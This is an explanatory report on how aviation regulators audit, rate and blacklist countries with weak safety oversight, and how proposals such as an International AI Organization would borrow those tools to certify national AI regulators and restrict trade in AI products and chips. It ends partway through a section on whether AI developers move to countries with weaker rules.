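# Aviation blacklists and market-access conditions as precedents for governing AI across countries

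## How does aviation deal with countries whose safety oversight is weak?

In civil aviation, every country licenses its own airlines, aircraft and pilots, and other countries let them in on the basis of those licences. Some countries do this badly. Since the 1990s, regulators elsewhere have responded by auditing countries' aviation authorities, publishing ratings of them, and blacklisting airlines that may not enter. These measures are aimed at weak jurisdictions, meaning countries that lack adequate safety rules for an activity or do not enforce the ones they have. They work through market-access conditions, which are requirements that a foreign company, its product or its home state must meet before the company may sell or operate somewhere.

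People who work on AI governance have taken an interest in these tools, and one proposal, for an International AI Organization, borrows from them directly. A trained AI model consists of model weights, which are learned numbers that anyone with a copy can run on suitable computers. The company or body that develops a model and makes it available is called the provider. It can keep the weights on its own or a cloud company's machines and let people use the model over the internet (a hosted model), or it can let anyone download the weights (an open-weight model).

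### Licences that other states must accept, on a condition

The legal foundation is the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, known as the Chicago Convention. Under it, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum safety standards. Article 33 requires each member to recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by an aircraft's home state if that state's requirements "are equal to or above the minimum standards" (reprinted in full in Sassofia's *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention*).

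Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's certificates for aircraft and licences for crew, which spares them from re-inspecting every foreign aircraft that lands. This duty applies only if the issuing state's requirements meet the minimum standards set under the convention. One of the convention's annexes applies much the same conditional rule to the air operator certificate, by which a state authorises a company to run an airline. Under Article 6, a scheduled airline also needs the permission of any state it flies into. A state can therefore lawfully keep out a badly supervised airline, but the 1944 text provided no way of finding out which states supervise badly.

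### ICAO's audits of states

ICAO began its current audit programme in 1999, after accidents had risen through the late 1980s and the 1990s. Its auditors examine states rather than airlines. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, they look for eight "critical elements" of oversight: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with staff and money, qualified inspectors, technical guidance, a licensing process, continuing surveillance of licence holders, and a process for fixing known problems.

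The working instrument is a long questionnaire. The edition that auditors used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, each tied to one critical element and to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. A state either satisfies a question or it does not. Its score, called effective implementation, is simply

effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

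so that a state with 700 applicable questions and 490 satisfactory answers scores 70. Each unsatisfactory answer produces a written finding, and the score goes up again only after the state has corrected every deficiency in the finding and ICAO has checked the evidence.

By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 members, though it audited Afghanistan and Iraq on documents alone. The six it had not audited were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. Across the 159 states with data from the past decade, the average score rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. States score 78% on having an aviation law but 57% on resolving known safety problems. The five elements that concern setting up a regulator (laws, institutions, staff and guidance) gained 9.6 points on average over the decade, while the three that concern its work (licensing, surveillance and enforcement) gained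 fewer than four.

ICAO has a separate flag for the worst cases, the "significant safety concern". By ICAO's definition, one arises when a state lets the holder of an authorisation keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. According to ICAO's *USOAP Results* page, the flag shows that the state is not overseeing safety sufficiently, and does not necessarily point to a fault in any particular airline, aircraft or airport. ICAO cannot ground airlines itself, but it sends its detailed findings to all member states, which decide what to do.

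ICAO rarely raises significant safety concerns. It raised one new concern in 2025, according to its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025). States also resolve them. Zimbabwe, for example, resolved one about its air navigation services in August 2026, according to ATCNews' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026).

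The programme's main practical weakness is its slow pace. ICAO carried out 15 safety oversight audits in 2025, and at that rate it would need about thirteen years to audit all its member states. *USOAP Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, reports seven postponed activities that year, and 2,862 new findings compared with 985 closed ones. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the monitoring office in 2026, told the newsletter that ICAO needs to explore time limits for old audit results, but it has decided nothing yet. Until it does, a published score may describe a regulator as it was many years ago.

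### The American ratings

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments and attaches a consequence to them. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* page, the programme looks at "a country's ability, not the ability of individual air carriers", to meet international standards. It uses ICAO's standards and the same eight critical elements. The FAA assesses only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or codeshare with a US airline (one airline sells seats on the other's flights under its own flight number).

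Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country is in Category 1 if its aviation authority licenses and oversees its airlines in line with ICAO standards, and in Category 2 if it does not. The FAA had three grades until 2000, when it merged the bottom two, "conditional" and "unacceptable". Since 2013 it has also dropped inactive countries from the list, meaning those with no flights to the United States or codeshares for four years and no significant dealings with the FAA. It publishes the category of every country that remains.

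Under a Category 2 rating from the FAA, a country's airlines can keep their existing American service but cannot add to it. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that this limit applied to Costa Rica's airlines when the FAA downgraded the country after an assessment in October 2018. India's downgrade in January 2014 had the same effect and also blocked new codeshares, according to CAPA's *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India's aviation safety oversight*. CAPA, an aviation consultancy, expected Jet Airways to suffer most, although the FAA had faulted the Indian authority and not Jet. India was then one of 16 countries in Category 2, out of 88 that the FAA had assessed; the others included Indonesia, the Philippines, Bangladesh, Ghana and Nicaragua. Category 1 carries no such limits. Bahrain received Category 1 as its first rating in November 2024, which allows its airlines to serve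 the United States and codeshare freely, according to the FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024).

The freeze hurts airlines that want to expand more than established ones, and it hurts a country with no American routes only to the extent that it wants some.

### The EU Air Safety List

Europe's version is harsher. It was a response to a series of crashes in the early 2000s that killed European citizens aboard foreign airlines, including Flash Airlines of Egypt, Tuninter of Tunisia and West Caribbean Airways of Colombia. According to Pierobon (2016), the European Commission interpreted the investigations as showing poor oversight by the operators and their national authorities in every case. The European Parliament approved the resulting Regulation 2111/2005 in December 2005, and the first list followed in March 2006.

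The regulation allows a total or partial ban where there is substantiated evidence of serious safety failings, judged against common criteria. According to the European Parliament's *Air transport* summary, the regulation was needed because enforcement of the Chicago standards was weak. The Commission decides on the advice of an Air Safety Committee, which, according to the European Commission's *EU Air Safety List* page, normally meets two or three times a year and has special procedures for emergencies. Member states must then enforce the bans on their territory. The Commission has amended the framework only twice since 2006, as Agence Europe's *European Commission has only twice amended regulatory framework* reports, and one amendment strengthened the right of defence of the airlines concerned.

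An airline on the EU's blacklist may not land in the EU or fly over it. The Commission also lists airlines that have never flown to Europe, to warn Europeans who might board them elsewhere (Delpero, 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why*).

The latest update, of June 2026, bans 154 airlines. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* gives the make-up:

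| Entry on the list, June 2026 | Airlines |
| --- | --- |
| All or nearly all airlines of 16 states with inadequate oversight | 126 |
| Airlines certified in Russia | 22 |
| Single airlines from other states | 6 |
| Total banned | 154 |
| Allowed to fly under restrictions | 2 |

### Rating a state and listing a company

The table mixes judgements of states with judgements of individual airlines, which need to be kept separate. An oversight rating is a published judgement of how well a state regulates an industry. The FAA's categories are only oversight ratings. The EU list includes 126 airlines from 16 states because of their regulators, and six single airlines because of their own failings. For example, the Commission added Air Express Algeria in June 2026 because its experts had found shortcomings in that company, while other Algerian airlines kept their access.

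Judging the state has a big practical advantage because one decision covers all its airlines. The Commission concedes that when it bans all of a country's airlines, it may not know the details of each one, but it doesn't need to. A new airline from that country is banned from the day it gets its certificate. The ban also puts pressure on the government, which is the only party that can fix the aviation authority. The drawback is that good airlines are banned because their regulator is bad. Listing individual airlines avoids this, but a lax authority can still license another unsafe one.

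In practice the EU combines the two approaches. The list before the June 2026 update banned all but two of Angola's airlines, according to EU Reporter's *Aviation Strategy for Europe*. An airline may therefore be exempted from a ban prompted by its regulator's poor rating, but it has to prove that it is safe.

The Russian entries raise a different question, whether a list can stay about safety when the state in question is also an adversary. The EU had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines in February 2022, through sanctions over the war. That April, the Commission put Russian carriers on the safety list for a separate reason. Russia had re-registered foreign-owned aircraft and let them fly without valid airworthiness certificates, which is a real breach of the Chicago system. Explaining why the same airlines need excluding twice still takes some care. The public seems to accept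 the distinction, at least in general. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) summarises a survey in which 75% of Europeans trusted the EU to update the list on safety criteria without political or economic influence.

### Whether any of this has made flying safer

The evidence for these tools is weaker than their reputation suggests. Most of it comes from the bodies that run them, and none of the assessments below compares rated or listed countries with similar countries that were not.

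ICAO's own attempt to measure the effect of its audits is a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. It compares the actual numbers with a projection, which multiplies each year's traffic by the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999. Actual accidents fall far below the projection after the audits begin. But there was no reason to expect the rate to stay constant while aircraft and cockpit warning systems kept improving, and ICAO itself credits technology and other oversight measures alongside its audits. The chart cannot separate the effect of the audits from these other causes.

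A second set of figures compares successive audits of the same state over the last ten years. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the average net gain of 4.9 points as a sign that auditing works. That may be right, but scores fell in 44% of repeat audits, and swings of 15 or 20 points in both directions suggest that either oversight is quite unstable or the scores are noisy. The states are also not a random sample, because ICAO considers earlier results and reported progress when it decides which states to audit. Finally, the scores measure how well regulators perform, not how many people die in accidents.

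Assessments of the EU list are more favourable but give fewer figures, and the two cited here are the European Commission's evaluations of its own work. *Checking the List* (Werfelman, 2010) reports that the Commission's 2009 review called the list "a success story from every angle", but also notes that some carriers had left it because they had stopped operating, so removal does not always mean that a carrier's safety improved. By the time of that review, the Commission had investigated more than 400 airlines from over 30 countries (European Commission, 2009). A decade later, *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (European Commission, 2019) described the list as a strong incentive for other countries to raise their standards.

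The size of the list is a crude check on whether bans improve oversight. It covered all the airlines of 15 countries in November 2009 and of 16 countries, some with exceptions, in June 2026. If bans reliably fixed regulators, one would expect the number to have fallen, unless other regulators were failing just as fast.

Better studies would be hard to do because fatal accidents have become so rare. ICAO counted four in 38 million flights in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a country whose airlines make 100,000 flights a year would expect one fatal accident in about ninety years. Even if its airlines were ten times as dangerous as the average, it would expect one about every nine years, so a before-and-after comparison for a single country could not detect an improvement within a reasonable time. Death counts vary even more. They rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, even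 though fatal accidents fell from ten to four, because one crash killed 260 people.

The record supports a narrower claim, that the tools change what governments and passengers do. In a Commission survey, only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline, although these are stated intentions and only 12% check the list before flying. Kyrgyzstan is the clearest recent case of a government responding. Its airlines had been on the list since the first edition in 2006. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the country's aviation authority suspended the operating certificates of five airlines as part of its effort to get off the list, leaving seven airlines in the country. The Commission removed the whole country from the list in June 2026.

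### What the system depends on

Aviation's tools depend on six conditions: an agreed standard, a trusted auditor, an operator tied to one state, a place where entry can be refused, a market worth entering, and a way to get off the list.

An agreed standard keeps enforcement from looking like bullying. The FAA and the European Commission both judge foreign aviation safety against ICAO's rules rather than American or European preferences. The FAA describes these rules as presumptively binding on every state that signed the convention. A government that gets a bad rating can dispute the facts, but it can hardly claim that it didn't know the rules.

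Someone then has to assess whether countries meet the standard, and other countries have to trust the assessment. ICAO can send auditors to almost any country, and it shares their findings with every member. Most states lack the staff and access to do their own assessments, so they rely on ICAO's or the FAA's. That reliance can weaken when a leading regulator makes mistakes, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

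An airline's operating certificate ties it to a state. One authority issues the certificate and can suspend it, as Kyrgyzstan's did five times. If the airline proves unsafe, everyone knows which government to contact, and the airline cannot escape its regulator by moving an office.

Refusing entry is also physically simple. An aircraft has to cross a border and land at an airport, in view of air traffic control and carrying a registration mark. The EU can therefore keep a listed airline out by withholding permission, without having to persuade it to stay away.

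These measures only put pressure on airlines that want access to the market imposing them. The FAA tacitly admits this by dropping countries with no American service from its ratings. The American and European markets are large enough that most airlines with international ambitions want access to at least one of them. The countries whose airlines stay on the EU list longest tend to be small or poor, probably because they have few routes to Europe to lose and little money to spend on inspectors.

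Finally, a state must be able to regain its standing, or it has no reason to improve its oversight. ICAO closes findings when it sees evidence that they have been fixed, the FAA restores Category 1 ratings, and the Commission reviews its list several times a year. The process can still take very long, as it did for Kyrgyzstan, which needed twenty years.

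## What would a similar system for AI look like?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the main attempt to copy this system for AI. It proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would set minimum standards for regulating advanced AI and certify the countries that meet them. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them chips. The IAIO is modelled on ICAO and two other bodies: the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which audits how countries regulate shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

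### Certifying states instead of companies

The IAIO would certify that a state's regulation meets an international standard, an approach called jurisdictional certification. It would not approve individual models or companies. To get a certificate, a state would have to write the standards into its own law and show that it can reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues would probably add a check on whether the regulation achieves its intended results. The aviation audits suggest that this check is wise, because states score much better on having a law than on resolving known safety problems.

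The proposal starts with civilian AI and excludes military and intelligence systems, because private companies were building most of the leading models and because arms control is slow. It concentrates on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, but the distinction between civilian and military is easier to maintain in aviation than in AI. A government can use the same AI model for tax advice and intelligence work, and it could shelter a project from inspection by moving it to the defence ministry.

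The IAIO could be a UN agency like ICAO, an independent non-profit, or a partnership between governments and private bodies. The authors suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. They hoped that a summit could start the process and that states would settle the structure within six months. That was optimistic, although negotiators finished the Chicago Convention in about a month. Three years after the proposal, no such organisation exists.

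### Three licences and their thresholds

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, under which every certified state would have to run three kinds of licence.

| Who or what needs a licence | Suggested threshold | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A frontier model | More than 10²⁴ operations in training | Tell the regulator about the data, training method and hardware in advance; undergo risk evaluations; protect the weights from copying |
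| An AI company | A set amount of training compute (no figure suggested) | Show that its systems are secure; follow guidance on sharing models; document past compliance |
| A data centre and its operator | More than 1,000 data-centre chips | Account for all chips bought; refuse unlicensed companies and projects; report customers who train frontier models |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Regulators count operations because the total used in training is a rough guide to what a model can do, and they can know it before training starts. (Compute is the general word for the specialised chips and data centres that do the work.)

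The threshold of 10²⁴ operations was only an example, and it was already low when it was suggested. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times that threshold. He writes that 10²⁶ had become the usual trigger for extra scrutiny, and considers a run of 2 × 10²⁹ possible by 2030. Extrapolating at a steady growth rate from GPT-4 to that figure would put the largest runs of 2026 at about 10²⁷, roughly a thousand times the suggested threshold. A licence at 10²⁴ would therefore also cover many smaller and older models.

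The data-centre threshold has become outdated in the same way. The best chips of 2023 could manage roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a thousand of them would need about a month to train a model of 10²⁴ operations, so the two thresholds fitted together reasonably well. They would need about eighty years for a run of 10²⁷. A thousand chips also no longer fill much of a building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) mentions Nvidia machines that hold 72 AI chips in a single rack, and fourteen of those would put an operator over the limit.

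Trager and colleagues say that the model threshold would need adjusting, but it is unclear whether it should go up or down. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they keep covering only a few frontier systems. But better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower them. A single threshold can't track both the largest models of the day and a fixed level of danger for long, so the IAIO would have to decide which of the two it was regulating.

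### Who inspects the companies

National regulators would inspect AI companies, and the IAIO would inspect the regulators. The main reason for this division is secrecy. Anyone who tests an advanced model thoroughly may learn about its algorithms, data and settings, which rival companies and governments would like to have. Trager and colleagues therefore want domestic agencies to serve as a "firewall" that limits what information reaches the international body.

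The paper acknowledges a gap in the firewall. To set good standards, the IAIO needs to know what the best developers can do. If a company found an algorithm that made training ten times more efficient, the computing threshold should probably change, but the company's home state might not want to explain why. The paper finds a partial answer in the IAEA. After the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to use intelligence from member states, which it protected by showing it to few staff and punishing leaks. The IAIO could do the same, or it could consider a standard that a state recommends without giving the technical reasons, though other states would have less reason to trust it.

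Harack and colleagues, who include four of the same authors, later described a second drawback. States under inspection will tend to prefer checks through national regulators to direct inspection because these protect their secrets, but they give everyone else less reliable information. That information is probably least reliable where it matters most, since the countries with the most advanced companies have the most to hide and their regulators' mistakes could do the most harm.

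Even with a firewall, the secrets are at risk, because the national regulator holds them and becomes a target itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that an American evaluation body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

The problem for small and poor states is that they can't afford a capable AI regulator. IAIO staff could inspect companies at the home state's request, and the home state would impose any penalties. This would spare the state the cost of building an agency, keeping it up to date and defending it against hackers. It would also make the inspections more credible abroad. The paper cites Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared his inspectors to a lift company because people would trust a lift's inspection notice less if the building's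 owner had done the inspection.

In aviation, help of this kind has worked at least once. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from four countries trained people on site, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. The EU still kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines until 2026, so outside help does not guarantee quick access to markets. The IAIO would also partly be judging its own work when it certified a state that used its inspectors.

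### Cutting off trade

The certificate would have force because other countries would make trade depend on it. A participating state would allow "the import or sale" of relevant AI products only if every jurisdiction in their supply chains was certified. It could also refuse to export advanced chips, models or other AI products to uncertified states. Under the proposal, exporters would coordinate, as members of existing export-control groups do, so that a buyer refused by one country couldn't buy from another. An appendix argues that trade law permits such restrictions.

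The import ban resembles the EU Air Safety List, but the export ban has no real counterpart in the aviation tools. Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, because governments already restrict chip exports for other reasons. A country could regulate AI well, hold a certificate, and still get no chips because the exporter regards it as a rival. That would weaken the incentive to seek a certificate.

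The US has already limited exports of AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the company concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone, and the public got Fable 5 back on 30 June. The order had nothing to do with how well foreign countries regulate AI, but it shows that an export limit can cut off permitted customers too when a company cannot easily separate them from the others. A rule based on countries would be easier to follow than one based on nationality, but it would still give foreign countries a reason to build or buy alternatives, and those that did would have less to lose from the next ban. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's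 embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, expects growing ambitions for "AI sovereignty" elsewhere to hinder American plans to export AI.

Trager and colleagues support their claim that trade penalties work by citing *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022). They cite it as showing that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects, and that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance law are the most likely to succeed. Only the second claim directly supports the IAIO. A treaty that lowers tariffs may work because all its members gain from the trade, which tells us little about whether import bans would make countries regulate AI. Even for agreements with enforcement provisions, the penalties may not explain the success, since governments may attach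 them mainly to agreements they already mean to keep.

### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Trade bans usually suffer from free riding. Suppose country X loses its certificate. If a member bans X's products, its companies lose a supplier and X may retaliate. The ban puts pressure on X to improve, which benefits every member whether or not it joins the ban. Each government would therefore prefer that the others impose it.

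Trager and colleagues suggest making the import and export bans part of the standard after a transition period. A member that kept trading freely with X would then fail the standard, lose its own certificate and face bans from all the other members. Each government would have to weigh its trade with X against its trade with the entire membership, and for most countries the trade with the membership would be worth more. Enforcement would become the default, and the collective-action problem would fall on governments that want to be lenient with X, because they would have to work together to change the rules.

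Aviation has nothing this strong. The FAA rates a country on how it oversees its own airlines, not on which countries' airlines it lets in. Shipping comes a bit closer, because ships from countries that follow the IMO's rules can face inspections and delays if they use ports in countries that don't. Some of the burden of a country's bad regulation therefore falls on those who do business there. The paper says that requiring states to put enforcement into domestic law has worked well in parts of maritime regulation, but it gives no figures.

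Problems arise when X is large. Suppose five members have AI markets worth 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10, and each government cares only about how much foreign market its companies can reach. If the largest member leaves for domestic reasons, the others must cut it off or lose their certificates.

- The member worth 25 can stay and reach 15 + 10 + 10 = 35, or leave and trade with the first leaver, worth 40. It leaves.
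- The member worth 15 can now reach 20 by staying or 65 by leaving. It leaves as well.
- Each of the last two can reach 10 by staying or 80 by leaving.

One exit has emptied the organisation. If one of the smallest members had left instead, the rest would each have given up 10 and kept at least 50, so nobody would have followed. Real governments care about more than market size, but the authors expect something similar. They warn that a key state's departure could set off a cascade, and that a few markets are big enough to cause one. The remaining members might rescue the scheme by dropping the condition and letting each government decide whether to enforce, but that would bring back the free riding.

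The condition also makes the organisation harder to start. A government that joins promises to cut off trade with countries it can't yet name, and the paper acknowledges that this takes more political will than the weaker version.

### A phone app as a test case

To see how the import ban would affect an ordinary product, suppose that Portugal has a certificate and country X does not. A small company in Lisbon sells a phone app that uses a model trained in X to summarise letters from the tax office.

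The app breaks the rule. Trager and colleagues want import standards to require that any AI involved in developing a product was trained in a certified jurisdiction. If the law covers sales as well as imports, it applies even though the company and its customers are all in Portugal. The regulator then has to find out which model the app uses, which is harder for some kinds of model than for others.

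If X's provider hosts the model, the app sends each letter abroad and gets a summary back. That leaves a trail of network traffic, bills and a contract. If the model is open-weight, the company may have downloaded it once from a website in a third country and retrained it on Portuguese tax letters under a new name. The model never passed through customs, and the finished app may look just like one built on a certified model.

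In a third case, the app contains no model, but the company's programmers wrote it with a coding assistant trained in X. The rule as worded still covers the app, because AI was involved in developing it. Inspecting the app could not reliably reveal that the assistant was used. When a large share of software is written with AI help, a strict reading of the rule would cover almost every program on sale.

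A regulator would therefore depend on companies' declarations and on records. The paper discusses chain-of-custody auditing, which the timber trade uses to follow certified wood from the forest to the shop, and notes that technical methods exist for marking digital files. Both work best when every supplier in the chain cooperates, and a company that has quietly used a free model from X has good reason not to cooperate. The paper concedes that software is harder to control than physical goods and says that export-control rules will probably have to keep evolving.

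The ban also penalizes a Portuguese company that has no influence over X's regulator. When the EU bans an airline, by contrast, the home state that failed to supervise the airline can correct the failure. If the developer in X charges for its model, it at least loses a customer, but if it gives the weights away, it loses no revenue and X's government is under little pressure.

A narrower rule would be more practical. It could apply only to models above the licensing threshold, and only when the product runs the model. This rule would work fairly well for hosted models from large, known providers, but poorly for open-weight models.

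### How far the aviation record supports the idea

Trager and colleagues support their claim that such regimes can succeed by noting that airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of the Chicago Convention, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew enormously. Flying certainly became much safer, but the audits, ratings and bans that the IAIO would copy date from the 1990s and later, so they did not exist for about two-thirds of that period. Like ICAO's own chart, the comparison can't separate their effect from that of better technology. Accident counts also vary a lot from year to year.

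A bigger difficulty is that the AI regulators that matter most belong to some of the world's largest economies, while the countries that stay longest on aviation's blacklists are mostly small or poor. The paper's chart of significant AI systems released in 2022 shows 36 systems from ten countries, including 16 from the United States, 8 from the United Kingdom and 3 from China. An IAIO that could not refuse a certificate to the United States or China would miss much of the risk, and one that did refuse might trigger the kind of unravelling described above. The proposal looks stronger as a precaution for later, when more countries can build dangerous models and some of them regulate badly. The paper expects capabilities to spread, though it calls the future distribution uncertain.

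They also concede that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than they did on aviation. All the permanent members of the UN Security Council want safe international flights, but some might see the IAIO's monitoring as a way to learn what rival countries' companies can do. Events in 2026 show signs of both division and agreement. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers six weeks in which AI executives joined the G7 leaders in France and all 193 UN members met in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. GCSP, a security policy institute in Geneva, finds in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers.

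Both findings could be right. A minimum standard needs agreement only on a short list of dangers, so the second finding is encouraging for something like the IAIO. But it is much easier for countries to agree that a danger exists than to let foreigners grade their regulators and cut off their trade. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that most international institutions lack the means to enforce rules on states and AI companies, and that the UN's habit of consensus could weaken any agreement to what the most reluctant states will accept.

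### A club of like-minded states

If a global body is out of reach, a few countries could set standards among themselves. Trager and colleagues think a small group can act faster, and that its members will share sensitive information more readily because they trust each other. But countries left out have less reason to regard the standards as legitimate or to follow them. Trager and colleagues think a global body and a smaller group could coexist, with a basic standard for everyone and a stricter one among allies.

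However, "club" can mean two different things. One kind starts small but admits any country that meets the standard. Trager, Kreps and Harack describe this kind in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, where they write that the IAIO could begin with just a few major players, whose trade rules would then give others a reason to join. The other kind picks its members because they are allies. A certificate from the first kind rates a country's oversight, while membership of the second mostly shows which countries are allied, and a country outside the alliance cannot earn it by regulating well.

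The most prominent proposal of 2026 is closer to the second kind. At the G7 summit in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a "U.S.-led standards body" working closely with the world's democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to take up the idea, but to make compliance compulsory and have governments and civil society help write the standards. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 also created, as proof that a small group can enforce its standards. But the enforcement it proposes concerns how companies behave, including towards competitors, and it does not suggest rating foreign regulators.

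American leadership may be a problem even among allies. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. Aviation largely avoided this problem because the FAA and the European Commission could both appeal to ICAO's rules, whereas an AI club would have to write its own.

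Chips are probably the strongest incentive a club could offer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests a club in which only countries that join a scheme for overseeing compute get access to the most advanced chips. Chips are physical objects and few companies make them, so this condition would be far easier to enforce than a ban on phone apps.

### What others have proposed since

Belfield develops the chip condition furthest. He proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, and a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar states without a certified regulatory regime from importing advanced chips. He regards the IAIO as the closest existing proposal, different only in degree. The IAIO would certify jurisdictions, while his agency would monitor individual companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. His plan is easier to enforce because it drops the attempt to trace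 AI through the supply chains of ordinary goods. It depends heavily on advanced AI continuing to need huge numbers of scarce chips, and Belfield says the case would be much weaker if that changed.

Several other plans resemble the aviation system less. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting how large training runs can get and in restricting some dangerous research. The IAIO proposal, by contrast, raised concerns about these two main rivals' diverging interests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold, above which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and company governance. The institutes could pause a project if they found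 the risks unacceptable. Both plans mainly check the AI development itself, and a state's general competence as a regulator matters less.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes a market-based system instead. Accredited private certifiers would test AI systems, and countries would recognise each other's certificates through the accreditation networks that already exist for other products. A careful company in a country with weak oversight could then show that its own systems are safe instead of being penalised for its government's failures, but the government would be under less pressure to improve.

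*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also counts enforcement as part of good regulation. One of its criteria for assessing countries' AI oversight is whether compliance reviews or market-access arrangements cover AI services from abroad. The consequence of failing is milder, since a country loses credit in the assessment but its trade isn't cut off.

The original authors have mostly moved on to related problems. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Trager, argued that Britain's planned AI law must have an international scope because the companies are scattered around the world. Such a law could give Britain influence abroad without a new organisation. Several of the original authors are based at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. No title since 2023 on its *Publications*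 page mentions certifying states, but several concern ways of checking what happens inside data centres and chip factories.

That shift makes sense, because a certificate is of little use if nobody can check the facts behind it. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort.

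## Do AI developers move to countries with weaker rules?

The IAIO proposal assumes that badly regulated countries could attract dangerous AI development unless other countries cut them off. Locating a company, its computers or its products somewhere because the rules are weaker is called regulatory arbitrage. There is little evidence that AI developers have moved for this reason. They have more often kept products out of strict markets, and the best-known move, by the start-up Manus, does not seem to have been about safety rules.

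### What people mean by a weak country

In this debate, "weak" can mean that a country has no AI rules, that it doesn't enforce the rules it has, or simply that other governments distrust it.

The United States is the obvious example of missing rules, since it has no overarching federal AI law (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*).

Poor enforcement is harder to spot because the law on paper looks fine. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study technology regulation, write that tech companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They say this only in passing, but it illustrates how one country can enforce a law weakly while its neighbours enforce the same law strictly. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes a similar risk under the EU's AI law. Member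 states run "sandboxes", where companies develop AI systems under a regulator's supervision, and some developers may choose the one that seems least strict.

China's case is mostly about distrust. China has strict controls on training data and foreign AI systems, according to Lancieri and colleagues, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the idea of a Chinese "wild west" largely a myth. Constantin reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (July 2026) that the two companies supply the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The worry was a gap in American export controls, which concerns who the customers are rather than how well Singapore or China regulates AI.

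A country can pass rules if it has none and hire inspectors if its enforcement is poor, but neither step would remove distrust. An honest oversight rating should therefore leave distrust out.

### Five ways around a rule

| What the company does | What it may escape | What still applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moves its legal home | The old home state's rules on AI companies | Product rules wherever it sells |
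| Trains its models abroad | Rules on training and data centres | Product rules wherever it sells |
| Rents computers abroad | Limits on importing chips | Any rules on cloud customers |
| Keeps a product out of a strict market | That market's product rules | Rules in its other markets |
| Publishes weights from a lenient country | Rules on releasing models | Rules on people who use the copies |

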